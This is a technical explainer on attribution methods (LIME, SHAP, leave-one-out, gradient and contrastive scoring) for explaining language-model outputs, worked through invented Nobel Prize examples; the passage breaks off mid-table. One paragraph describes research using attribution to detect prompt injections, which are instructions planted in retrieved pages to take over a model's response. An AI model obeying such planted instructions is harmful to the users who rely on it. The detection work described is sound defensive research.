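# Explaining generated text after the fact: LIME, SHAP, RISE and gradient attribution on language models

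## What an attribution of generated text is

An input attribution is a list of scores, one for each part of a prompt, that measures how much each part contributed to the text a language model generated. If the prompt contains a question and three sentences from an encyclopedia, each sentence gets a score, and a high score means that the answer depended heavily on that sentence. Attribution is post hoc, meaning that the scores are computed after the model has generated its text, without changing the model. The best-known methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), come from research on classifiers, whose output is already a number, such as the probability that an email is spam. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) lists what makes generated text harder to explain: the output is text, every query to a large model is expensive, and the input can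 be a whole paper or news article.

### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in English most tokens are roughly words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prefix "So long and thanks for". The model in the book's figure gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with less for "your" and "that". To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. A model answers questions the same way. Answers tend to follow questions in the training text, so after "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin".

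The probability of a longer output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. For "all the" that makes 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. An answer of several hundred tokens multiplies several hundred such numbers, and the product soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. For this reason, as the 2025 draft of the same textbook explains, people work with log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, which add where the probabilities multiply. The logarithm of 0.44 is −0.82 and that of 0.77 is −0.26. They sum to −1.08, which converts back to 0.34. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens:

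log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A log probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the higher the probability. Lowering it by 1 divides the probability by about 2.7, so −1 is 37%, −2 is 14%, and −7 is a little under one in a thousand. A difference between two log probabilities therefore corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. A fall from −9 to −10 counts as much as a fall from −1 to −2, although only the second is likely to change what a user sees.

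Anyone with access to the probabilities can also compute the sum for an answer the model did not write, by feeding in the prompt followed by that answer and reading off the probability of each token. They can therefore keep the answer fixed, change the prompt, and measure how the answer's log probability changes.

### What people use the scores for

Companies use language models to summarise meetings, pull the key points out of legal documents and answer doctors' questions. In each case, the user may want to know whether the output is based on the source. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model's summary of a news story mentions a motorway. The high-scoring phrases in the article include "M54", the name of the road, which suggests that the model generalised from the source rather than inventing the motorway.

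The other main use of attribution is investigating wrong answers. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds passages that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the passages that caused the model to generate it. Ordinary citations are corroborative. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, a search for support may find nothing, while a contributive method should identify the misread passage. If the statement came from what the model learned in training, no passage should score high. The same paper used attribution to look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a retrieved page to take over the model's response. The planted text was the top-scoring source more than 95% of the time. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, was better at judging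 whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the top-scoring sentences than when it saw the whole context. Both results are from 2024 and are weak evidence of how large the benefit is with current models. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also applies attribution to the intermediate "thoughts" that some models write before their final response.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating two properties that researchers often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A list of attribution scores can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a model learned in training who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and makes no use of the encyclopedia sentences in its prompt. Highlighting the sentence that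 names the winner would be plausible to almost any reader but unfaithful, because the model would have written the same answer without it. A model's explanation of its own answer can be unfaithful too. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, object that such an explanation comes from the same process it is supposed to check.

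Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a determined critic can find a counterexample to nearly any method. Measuring this degree is hard. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, so their conclusions can differ across tasks and models. For input attributions, the workable standard is that the scores match what the output depends on, which is narrower than capturing the reasoning process. Cohen-Wang and colleagues frame this as a test in which removing a part of the context should substantially affect the response if that part led to it.

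### Perturbation and gradients

A perturbation-based method changes the input, queries the model again and compares the target scores. The target score is the single number that the attribution explains, such as the log probability of the answer. LIME and RISE make many random deletions, while Shapley values average the effect of each part of the input over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Gradient-based methods instead take the derivative of the target score with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The derivative gives the rate at which the score would change if the embedding changed slightly.

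Gradients require access to the model's internals. Anyone can get this access with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, but most outsiders can reach a closed model only through an app or a programming interface. Perturbation works without internal access but still needs a target score, and closed models do not always supply log probabilities. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post on the Mindful Modeler newsletter, reports that some return none and others return only those of the few most likely tokens. A short list is especially awkward for attribution because deleting an important sentence, the case one wants to measure, can push the answer off the list. With text-only access, the remaining option is to have the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and score its similarity to the original answer.

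### The Nobel Prize example

Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, illustrate their method with the question of who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics. One of the documents in the prompt gives the answer, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen in 1901, but under random masking the output sometimes turns into "Marie Curie". A smaller version of this case is easy to work through by hand. The prompt asks "Who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics?" and supplies three sentences:

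- A: Wilhelm Röntgen received the first Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901.
- B: The first physics laureate was Wilhelm Röntgen.
- C: The first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Marie Curie.

C is false. The target score is the log probability of the answer "Wilhelm Röntgen", and v(S) is that score when the prompt keeps only the sentences in the set S. Three sentences give eight such sets. The values below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

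| Sentences kept | v(S), invented | Probability of "Wilhelm Röntgen" |
|---|---|---|
| none | −7 | 0.09% |
| A | −1 | 37% |
| B | −1 | 37% |
| C | −10 | 0.005% |
| A, B | −1 | 37% |
| A, C | −2 | 14% |
| B, C | −2 | 14% |
| A, B, C | −1 | 37% |

With no sentences, the name has a probability below 0.1%, so this imaginary model learned little about the prize in training. Either correct sentence alone raises the probability to 37%, and adding the other doesn't change it.

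The simplest attribution one can compute from such a table is the leave-one-out score. It is the fall in the target score when one removes a single unit (a part of the input that gets one score, here a sentence) and keeps all the others:

- A: v(ABC) − v(BC) = −1 − (−2) = 1
- B: v(ABC) − v(AC) = −1 − (−2) = 1
- C: v(ABC) − v(AB) = −1 − (−1) = 0

This takes one query per unit, plus one for the full prompt. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes essentially the same procedure for tokens or spans and calls it occlusion. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls it takes to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once.

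A and B matter more than their small scores suggest, and C is harmful even though its score suggests it has no effect. Removing A and B together lowers the target score from −1 to −10, a fall of 9, whereas their separate scores add up to 2. Removing only one has little effect because the other makes up for it. C lowers the target score by 3 points when added to an empty prompt and by 1 point when added to a single correct sentence. It appears harmless in the full prompt only because A and B together correct it.

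The problem is worse if C was never in the prompt. Removing A then changes nothing, since v(AB) − v(B) = 0, and the same is true of B. Both sentences would score zero, even though together they raise the probability of the answer four-hundredfold. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to decide where an answer came from. If no part of the context has a positive score, it labels every part as covered by knowledge already in the model's weights. Applied to A and B alone, this rule would attribute the answer to training, even though the model almost never gives that answer without the sentences.

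Leave-one-out scores are fine when the effects of removing different parts of the input add. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found two sentences responsible for a response, and removing both had close to the sum of their separate effects. Long documents, however, repeat themselves. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checked questions about long PDFs and found that for 19.5% of them, the document restated a required fact outside the place that annotators had marked as the evidence. The researchers then tested GPT-6.1 Sol and three small open models on inputs that contained such a copy. The models kept 76% to 94% of their previously correct answers when only the marked place was covered, but 20% to 53% when every annotated copy was covered. So for 41% to 56% of the correct answers, the single removal made the evidence look unnecessary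 although the answer depended on the fact. The samples were small (25 to 32 answers per model), and every input contained a copy by design, so these percentages apply only when evidence repeats. Covering all the copies also can't reveal which one the model used.

Researchers do not all agree on what A and B should score. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, discuss nearly the same case: one person says to turn left for the café, a second repeats the advice, and a third says to turn right. They want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none, because repetition adds no information. But their own score, which measures what a unit adds once all the others are known, gives exact duplicates zero each, so the first person gets no credit either. (They call this score RISE, but it is unrelated to the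 random-masking method of the same name.) *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns teams of AI agents, argues that clones should receive equal credit and criticizes leave-one-out for collapsing when clones are present. On the Nobel values, at least, there is no reason to give A more credit than B, since swapping the two leaves every value in the table unchanged. Shapley values give one answer to the separate question of how much credit they should share.

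Getting better scores than these requires several decisions before computing anything. The first is which number to explain, which is harder to choose when the model returns only text. The next are which units of text to score and what removing one means, since deleting a sentence and replacing it with something neutral can give different results. The scores can then be computed from random masks, Shapley values or gradients. Thirty sentences already allow more than a billion masks, so long documents also require ways of reducing the number of queries. The scores are safe to interpret only after they have been tested against the model's behaviour and compared across methods.

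## Turning generated text into a number

A language model returns text, so someone has to choose a number to represent it before any method can compute scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the word scalarizer for a function that turns the output into a number. The choice affects the scores. In the Nobel example, sentence C scores 0 under one reasonable target and −5 under another.

### The log probability of a fixed answer

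The target in the Nobel example is the log probability of the original answer y under each changed prompt. Write x_S for the prompt that keeps only the units in S, and n for the number of tokens in y. The target is either the sum of the tokens' log probabilities or their average:

v_sum(S) = log P(y | x_S)

v_avg(S) = v_sum(S) / n

Because the model generates no new text, the value is the same every time, apart from rounding errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that the LIME implementation in Captum, an open-source attribution library, takes the sum. Their own method takes the average to adjust for length.

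For a single answer, the sum and the average give the same ranking, because n is the same for every mask. If "Wilhelm Röntgen" has four tokens, averaging turns the leave-one-out scores of 1, 1 and 0 into 0.25, 0.25 and 0. But suppose the model writes 200 tokens about the early Nobel Prizes, and removing A and B together lowers the log probability of the name by 9 and changes nothing else. The sum falls by 9 but the average by only 0.045, so a cut-off that worked for short answers would discard the two sentences that supplied the name. Sums have the opposite problem, because long answers get large scores simply by containing more tokens for the prompt to influence.

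With either version, many small effects can still outweigh one important one. An instruction about style that shifts each of the 200 tokens by 0.05 has a total effect of 10, more than the effect of the facts on the name. The remedy is to sum over only the tokens of interest, here the name, while still giving the model everything before them. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines its target this way, as a sum over any chosen positions in the response.

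A fixed answer also ties the score to one wording. If deleting a sentence makes the model answer "It was Röntgen" instead, the log probability of "Wilhelm Röntgen" falls even though both answers name the same person.

### One token at a time

The SHAP library computes a separate set of scores for each token of the output. Each set explains the token's log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the token's probability given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the fixed answer. The log odds are almost the same as the log probability for unlikely tokens but much more sensitive for near-certain ones, where a rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the log probability and 2.3 to the log odds.

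Explaining a single output token is useful when the question depends on one word. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* fills in the blank in "I know many people who are [target]" with different nationalities, and measures how much each input token contributes to the word "vodka" in the reply "They love their vodka!". For a whole answer, the scores form a table with a row for each input token and a column for each output token. In an example from *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a question with 8 tokens and a reply with 6 produce 48 scores. Someone who wants to know which input sentence mattered has to pick a column or combine them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues add up each row, which is valid for Shapley values because the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values.

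Picking a column can mislead, because the earlier tokens of the answer stay in place. Suppose that, in the Nobel example, the log probability of −1 with all three sentences consists of −0.9 for "Wilhelm" and −0.1 for "Röntgen", and the −10 with C alone consists of −9.5 and −0.5. Removing A and B lowers the log probability of "Wilhelm" by 8.6 but that of "Röntgen" by only 0.4. A user who asks where "Röntgen" came from, surely the more natural question, would find that A and B hardly mattered, because the surname is easy to predict from the first name.

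### Why this answer and not that one

Often the question is why the model gave one answer instead of another. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) developed explanations of this kind for text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, and Yin and Neubig (2022) extended them to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. In Yin and Neubig's example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary gradient explanation usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". This is accurate but doesn't explain why the model chose "barking", because "from" calls for some verb ending in "-ing" and supports "crying" and "walking" just as well.

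The contrastive target is the difference between two log probabilities:

v(S) = log P(y | x_S) − log P(y′ | x_S)

where y′ is the alternative. Anything in the prompt that raises both by the same amount cancels. For single tokens the formula becomes simpler still. A model computes a raw score z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and log P(a) = z_a − log Σ exp(z), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The second term is the same for every token, so the difference is just z_a − z_b, and the rest of the vocabulary no longer matters.

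In the Nobel example the obvious alternative is "Marie Curie". The values for Röntgen below come from the earlier table, and those for Curie are invented as well:

| Sentences kept | log P("Wilhelm Röntgen") | log P("Marie Curie") | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| B, C | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| A, C | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| A, B | −1 | −8 | 7 |

The leave-one-out scores are now 2 for A, 2 for B and −5 for C. C scored 0 with the plain log probability, but the contrast shows that it made the wrong answer more likely.

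The drawback is that the scores depend on the choice of alternative. A score also doesn't show which of the two probabilities changed. For example, C's −5 comes entirely from the change in Curie's probability. If the two answers have different lengths, summing each answer's token log-probabilities is better than averaging them, because averaging weights the two answers differently and the difference no longer corresponds to a ratio of probabilities.

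### Which interfaces return log probabilities

All the targets so far need the model's probabilities, which some of the strongest closed models do not provide as of late 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log probabilities. In March 2026, users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, obtained them from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, but only with the reasoning effort set to "none", a setting GPT-6 Astra does not have. Even then, requests for the probabilities of alternative tokens often ended in a server error. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* reports that Claude returns no log probabilities and Gemini returns only those of the top few tokens. That post discusses GPT-5, so it may be out of date.

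The log probabilities an interface returns may be of little use for attribution, because they usually belong to the text the model has just written in reply to the changed prompt, while the target requires the probability of the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues obtained that probability from Granite-3.3-8B, a small IBM model, through an interface that could score its input. They requested zero new tokens and the log probabilities of the text they had submitted. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do the same.

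### Comparing the new text with the old

With text-only access, the target is the similarity between the original answer y and the new answer y′ to each changed prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested five ways of measuring it, each of which needs a language model to do the scoring:

- Embedding similarity turns each answer into a single vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two.
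- BERTScore gives every token a vector that depends on its context, matches the tokens of one answer to similar tokens in the other, and combines the similarities into one score.
- BARTScore is the average log probability that the scoring model assigns to y when its input is y′. The formula is that of v_avg, with the new answer in place of the prompt.
- The SHAP library's method, as they reconstructed it from the code, is close to BARTScore with a summarization model. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* describes it as an approximation to the log odds.
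- The entailment score is the log odds, according to a model trained to judge inferences, that y′ follows from y. They also required y to follow from y′.

To see how well these replace the log probability, they computed attributions with each scalarizer and compared the rankings with the log-probability ranking. The figures below are Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They used their variant of LIME on two models. DistilBART wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles (the XSUM dataset), and Flan-T5-Large answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD).

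| Scalarizer | DistilBART, XSUM | Flan-T5-Large, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Entailment | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| SHAP's method | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.38 |

These correlations are modest. The text-only scalarizers agree much more closely with one another. On XSUM, BERTScore and embedding similarity correlate at 0.91, and BARTScore and SHAP's method at 0.95, so computing both scalarizers in either pair adds little. The SQuAD correlations probably understate the agreement. Cosine similarity between the lists of scores, which depends mostly on the largest scores, was 0.82 to 0.86 there. This suggests that the scalarizers largely agree on the few words that matter most and disagree on the order of the rest.

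A second test removed the highest-scoring parts of each article, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the output changed. An attribution usually did best when the test used the same scalarizer that had produced it. When the test used a different one, attributions based on log probability did best, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probability wherever it is available. Among the scalarizers that work without it, BERTScore came closest to it. Both models are very small by current standards (306 million and 770 million parameters), and the ranking may not hold for the long, varied answers of a model from 2026.

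Comparing texts has weaknesses whichever similarity measure is used. If the model always picks its most likely token, deleting a sentence from the input can cut the probability of the answer from 90% to 55% without changing a word of the output, so the sentence gets an importance score of zero. Harmless rewording can also lower similarity sharply. In an illustration from the same paper, the question is where Beyoncé was born. Shortening the answer from "She was born and raised in Houston" to "She was born in Houston" lowers the similarity to 0.4 out of 1, although both give the same birthplace. Conversely, two long answers that differ only in the name of the prizewinner can score as very similar because they share nearly all their words. Entailment should catch that difference better than embedding similarity does.

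Rezaee and colleagues train a separate model on many prompts and responses from a closed model, teaching it to give real pairs a better score than mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a chosen sentence of the response. Once trained, it needs no further queries to the closed model. However, its scores show which sentences tend to go together in that model's past output, and the paper describes them as observational rather than causal. They are weaker evidence about a single answer than deleting a prompt sentence and seeing how the answer changes.

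### Telling a change from noise

Language models usually sample their tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the answer changes after a deletion, the change may therefore be due to chance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the most likely token. This isn't always possible. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls the randomness.

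Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare sets of answers instead of single answers. They sample several answers to the original prompt and several to the altered one, and convert all of them to embeddings. The similarities among the original answers show how much the output varies by itself. The similarities between original and altered answers show whether the alteration adds anything. Their measure of the gap is the energy distance, which in terms of distances between answers is:

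2 × (mean distance between the sets) − (mean distance within the original set) − (mean distance within the altered set)

The gap is zero when the two distributions are the same. A hypothesis test then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the alteration had no effect.

Suppose the model answers "Röntgen" 80% of the time and "Curie" 20%, and deleting sentence A changes this to 60% and 40%. Let the distance between two answers be 0 if the names match and 1 if they differ. Two answers to the original prompt differ 32% of the time, and two answers to the altered prompt differ 48% of the time. An answer to the original prompt differs from an answer to the altered one 44% of the time, so a single pair of answers is almost no evidence of a change. The energy distance is 2 × 0.44 − 0.32 − 0.48 = 0.08. With ten answers per prompt, the 20-point change in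 the share of "Röntgen" is about as large as its standard error. With a hundred, it is about three times as large, which is reasonably convincing, but leave-one-out scores for 30 sentences would then take 3,100 generated answers.

With enough samples, even a trivial change in phrasing can produce a small p-value, so a small p-value doesn't imply a large effect. Testing 30 irrelevant sentences at the usual 5% level will also flag one or two of them by chance, on average. It is safer to rank sentences by effect size and use p-values only to exclude those whose effect could be noise.

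### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. Call the chain z. The probability of the chain and answer together splits into two parts:

log P(z, y | x) = log P(z | x) + log P(y | x, z)

One option is to keep the chain of thought fixed and explain only the answer. But the chain often states the answer already. If it ends with "so the winner was Röntgen", deleting sentence A from the prompt will hardly affect the answer, even if the name came from A.

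In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B, an open model, on questions that required finding several facts in a long text. Using AttnLRP, a gradient-based method, they found that the reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total attribution, rising to more than 90% as chains grew longer. Of the prompt tokens known to contain the evidence, 26% ranked in the top tenth of the prompt by attribution when the model answered directly, but fewer than 10% did when it reasoned first.

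Their method, FlashTrace, follows the attribution back through the chain. The first step divides the answer's attribution between the prompt and the chain. The second step takes the chain as its target and weights each reasoning token by its score from the first step. If the first step gives 10% to the prompt and 90% to the chain, and the second gives 60% of the chain's share to the prompt, the prompt's total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.64. The other 36% stays in the chain unless one takes more steps. FlashTrace estimates how much information flows from each token and never gives a negative score, so it could not mark sentence C as harmful.

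Liang and colleagues use the summed log probability of the reasoning chain and answer as a single target. Their method, DeltaTrace, compares the original prompt with one in which neutral tokens replace the parts under study, and divides the difference in the target among those parts. Scores can be negative, and they add up to the whole difference. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace and five other methods on 10 of 13 tasks. The test masks the top-scoring tokens and measures how fast the probability of the response falls. It scores the same fixed chain and answer that DeltaTrace uses as its target, which gives DeltaTrace an advantage. The problem of long answers is also especially severe with a joint target, because a chain of two thousand tokens can outweigh a two-word answer in the sum.

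The two papers disagree about how serious the original difficulty is. On a task that involves following variable assignments through a text, Pan and colleagues report that AttnLRP put 21% of the evidence in the top tenth of tokens and FlashTrace put 70% there. Liang and colleagues report 83% and 72% for the same methods, task and model. The gap may arise because Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens of the passage itself. If so, a chain can absorb most of the attribution and still leave the prompt sentences in the right order, which is enough for many purposes.

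The remaining option is to have the model generate new reasoning for each changed prompt and compare only the final answers. This measures the total effect of a sentence, including its effect on the reasoning, so it comes closest to what most people mean when they ask whether the model would have said the same thing without it. It is also the only option when a provider hides the chain. But every query requires generating a full chain, and the answers vary from run to run. Rare answers are impractical to measure this way. "Wilhelm Röntgen", which has a log probability of −10 with C alone, would appear about once in 22,000 runs. A practical compromise is to use a fixed chain to find the few sentences that seem to matter, and regenerate the chain only for those.

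## Choosing the parts of the input and how to remove them

Each leave-one-out score in the Nobel example measures the effect of deleting one sentence. Splitting the input into other units, or removing them in another way, would give different scores.

### From tokens to documents

The smallest unit is the token. Tokens need no further segmentation because the model's tokenizer has already divided the text, and they suit gradient-based methods, which work token by token. But they are too small for most readers, since a prompt of 200 tokens gets 200 scores, many of them for commas and words like "the". A perturbation-based method also needs at least one query for each token. Words are easier to read and still fine enough for cases where one name or number decides the answer. A sentence is normally a complete statement, and the prompt stays readable when it is removed. Whole documents make sense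 when search results fill the prompt and the user wants to know which page the answer came from.

Scoring larger units takes less computation but can hide opposite effects within a unit. If one sentence gives the right prizewinner and the wrong year, its single score combines the effects of both. Some methods therefore score large units first and split only those with high scores.

Phrases are a compromise between words and sentences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues obtain them from a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. Their algorithm starts at the root, usually the main verb. It makes each branch below the maximum length (ten words in their experiments) a phrase and repeats the procedure on longer branches. This would divide sentence A into roughly "Wilhelm Röntgen", "received", "the first Nobel Prize in Physics" and "in 1901". A second pass merges fragments,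 such as a lone preposition, with their neighbours. It is unclear whether readers want this much detail. Of the 88 people in their user study, 56% preferred highlighting that divided the top sentences into phrases and 44% preferred whole sentences, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When a program fills in a prompt from a form, the fields are natural units. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) recommends grouping fields that depend on each other, such as a city and its state, or a name and its pronoun. If a method replaces the city but keeps the state, it may test the model on an unlikely combination such as Boston, Texas. Grouping also avoids the problem with sentences A and B, where each looked unimportant because the other carried the same information.

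### Parts to leave unscored

Most studies keep some of the prompt in place for every query and give it no score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues exclude punctuation, system prompts, the markers that a chat template puts around each message, and, in question answering, the question itself. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) likewise holds the template markers fixed. Deleting a marker mostly tests whether the model can handle a malformed conversation. Deleting the question changes the task, so the question would get a very high score from which the user would learn nothing.

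The fixed parts stay in the input when computing every value v(S), including the one for the empty set. In the Nobel table, "none" means a prompt with the question and no sentences. All the scores are therefore conditional on the question, and rewording it could change them.

Instructions need scores when the user wants to know which ones the model followed. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, tests its scores in one case by altering only the image and in another by altering both the image and the question. It leaves the template unchanged in both cases.

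### Words split over several tokens

Tokenizers split rarer words into pieces, and scoring the pieces separately can understate the word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* scored prompts with the headings "Passage" and "Question" on five small models. All five split "Passage" in two, and it scored lower than "Question", which stayed whole. In another prompt, only GPT-Neo split the heading "Sentence", and the word scored lower in GPT-Neo than in the other models. One likely reason is that "Pass" still suggests "Passage" when "age" is missing.

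The remedy is to remove all the pieces of a word together. Adding up their separate leave-one-out scores doesn't work, just as it didn't for sentences A and B. But splitting is only one cause of poor token scores. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found that GPT-2's tokenizer splits Hindi far more than French, yet the attributions they tested on GPT-2 were much worse in French.

### Units for a particular task: FeatureSHAP

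Programmers think about requirements and blocks of code, which rarely match tokens or sentences. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureSHAP, which removes units of this kind. For code generation, GPT-4.1-mini divides the request into pieces such as "The string search is case-sensitive", and a check confirms that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the request exactly. For code summarisation, a parser separates the function's declaration from its top-level statements. FeatureSHAP then deletes units, compares the new output with the original, and estimates Shapley values from the similarities.

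Because a language model does the splitting, the units can vary between runs. Over ten runs, the most common split of a request appeared 8.6 times on average, but for some requests it appeared only twice. The model's splits matched those of a human annotator, who was one of the researchers, much better than splits at full stops did.

To test FeatureSHAP's scores, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive". They kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same, so the sentence should have scored near zero. The scores for each prompt add up to 1. In code generation, FeatureSHAP gave the sentence 0.010 to 0.029 on average, depending on the model. TokenSHAP, which scores each token, gave the sentence's tokens a total of 0.044 to 0.102, and random scoring gave them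 about 0.17. In a harder version, the inserted text came from another programming task. FeatureSHAP again did better than TokenSHAP, but asking GPT-5-mini to assign the scores worked about as well in some cases.

This test keeps only the cases where the output is unchanged. That guarantees the inserted sentence a leave-one-out score of zero, so even the simplest method would pass. The test also doesn't show whether the relevant units have the right scores.

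FeatureSHAP's savings are clearer. In code generation, it needed about 7 altered prompts per request, against 142 for TokenSHAP. With GPT-4.1-nano, this cut the time from 51 seconds to 15 and the cost from about 1.5 cents to 0.2 cents. Part of the saving comes from evaluating only what the researchers call the essential combinations of units. Eight units have 256 combinations, so seven queries give only very rough Shapley values, and the results may share the weaknesses of leave-one-out scores.

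The researchers also surveyed 37 people from their own academic network, including 26 doctoral or master's students and 7 people working in industry. Each person rated six explanations. The median ratings for both faithfulness and usefulness were 4 out of 5, although one code-generation example got only 3 for faithfulness. The faithfulness question asked whether the highlighted parts matched the participant's own view of what mattered, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Nobody rated token-level highlighting for comparison, so the survey can't show whether people would have liked it less. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the rest.

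### What removal can mean

There are five common ways to remove a unit, and each one measures something different.

- **Deletion** takes the text out and closes the gap. The score measures how the model responds to a shorter prompt, in which all the later tokens have also moved to earlier positions.
- **A placeholder**, such as a mask or padding token, fills the gap and keeps the length the same. The score then includes the model's response to the placeholder.
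- **Zeroing** replaces the token's embedding with a vector of zeros. A related method blocks the model's attention to the token, so that no other position can use it. Both require access to the model's internals.
- **Substitution** puts another plausible word in the same place. The score compares the original word with that particular alternative.
- **Averaging** tries many possible words and weights each by how well it fits the context. The score measures what the original word adds to what the rest of the text already implies.

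A user with text-only access cannot use zeroing and usually cannot insert a real padding token. They can still delete text, replace it with other text, or type a placeholder such as "[removed]", which the model will process as ordinary text.

### Text unlike the training data

Removing part of the input can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves the ungrammatical "This movie great". If the model's output changes, the cause may be the missing word or the bad grammar.

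*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem on a film review classifier. The classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 89.0%, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" gave 97.7%, so most of the comma's apparent importance came from the padding token.

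In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that the score is accurate for this model, since the padding did change the prediction. They object that the score partly reflects the random seed, while people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words and then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for the mask token alone, an input for which its training gave no correct answer. That output depends largely on accidents such as the network's random initial weights.

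Hase and colleagues also measured how much each rule lowers accuracy when 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens are removed at random from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered it least. On sentences from film reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention with RoBERTa, and zeroing was up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens with BERT. Averaging was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule. Training the classifiers on inputs with missing tokens nearly eliminated the differences but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points. Few users can retrain a large language model for this purpose, and the explanation would then describe a different model.

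The advice to use mask tokens doesn't apply well to text generators. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on text with masked words, but most generators were trained only to continue ordinary text. Basu and Chakraborty report that masking produces degenerate outputs in such models, and they use deletion and substitution instead. By contrast, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with [MASK] and argues that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. That claim seems doubtful for any model that didn't see the token in training.

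*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids using start and end tokens as fillers because they can act as attention sinks, positions that attract a large share of the model's attention regardless of the text. Padding tokens can't always be kept separate from end tokens, since Qwen models use the same token for both. In the paper's main comparison, using padding instead of zeroing didn't change how its method ranked against the alternatives on Llama and Qwen.

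### One sentence with "not"

Even when every version of the prompt reads naturally, the removal rules can give different results. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "The first Nobel Prize in Physics did not go to Marie Curie" and asks whether she won it. The target score is the log probability of the answer "No", and the unit is the word "not". The probabilities below are invented.

| Rule | Text in the prompt | Probability of "No" | Score of "not" |
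|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | did not go to | 90% | – |
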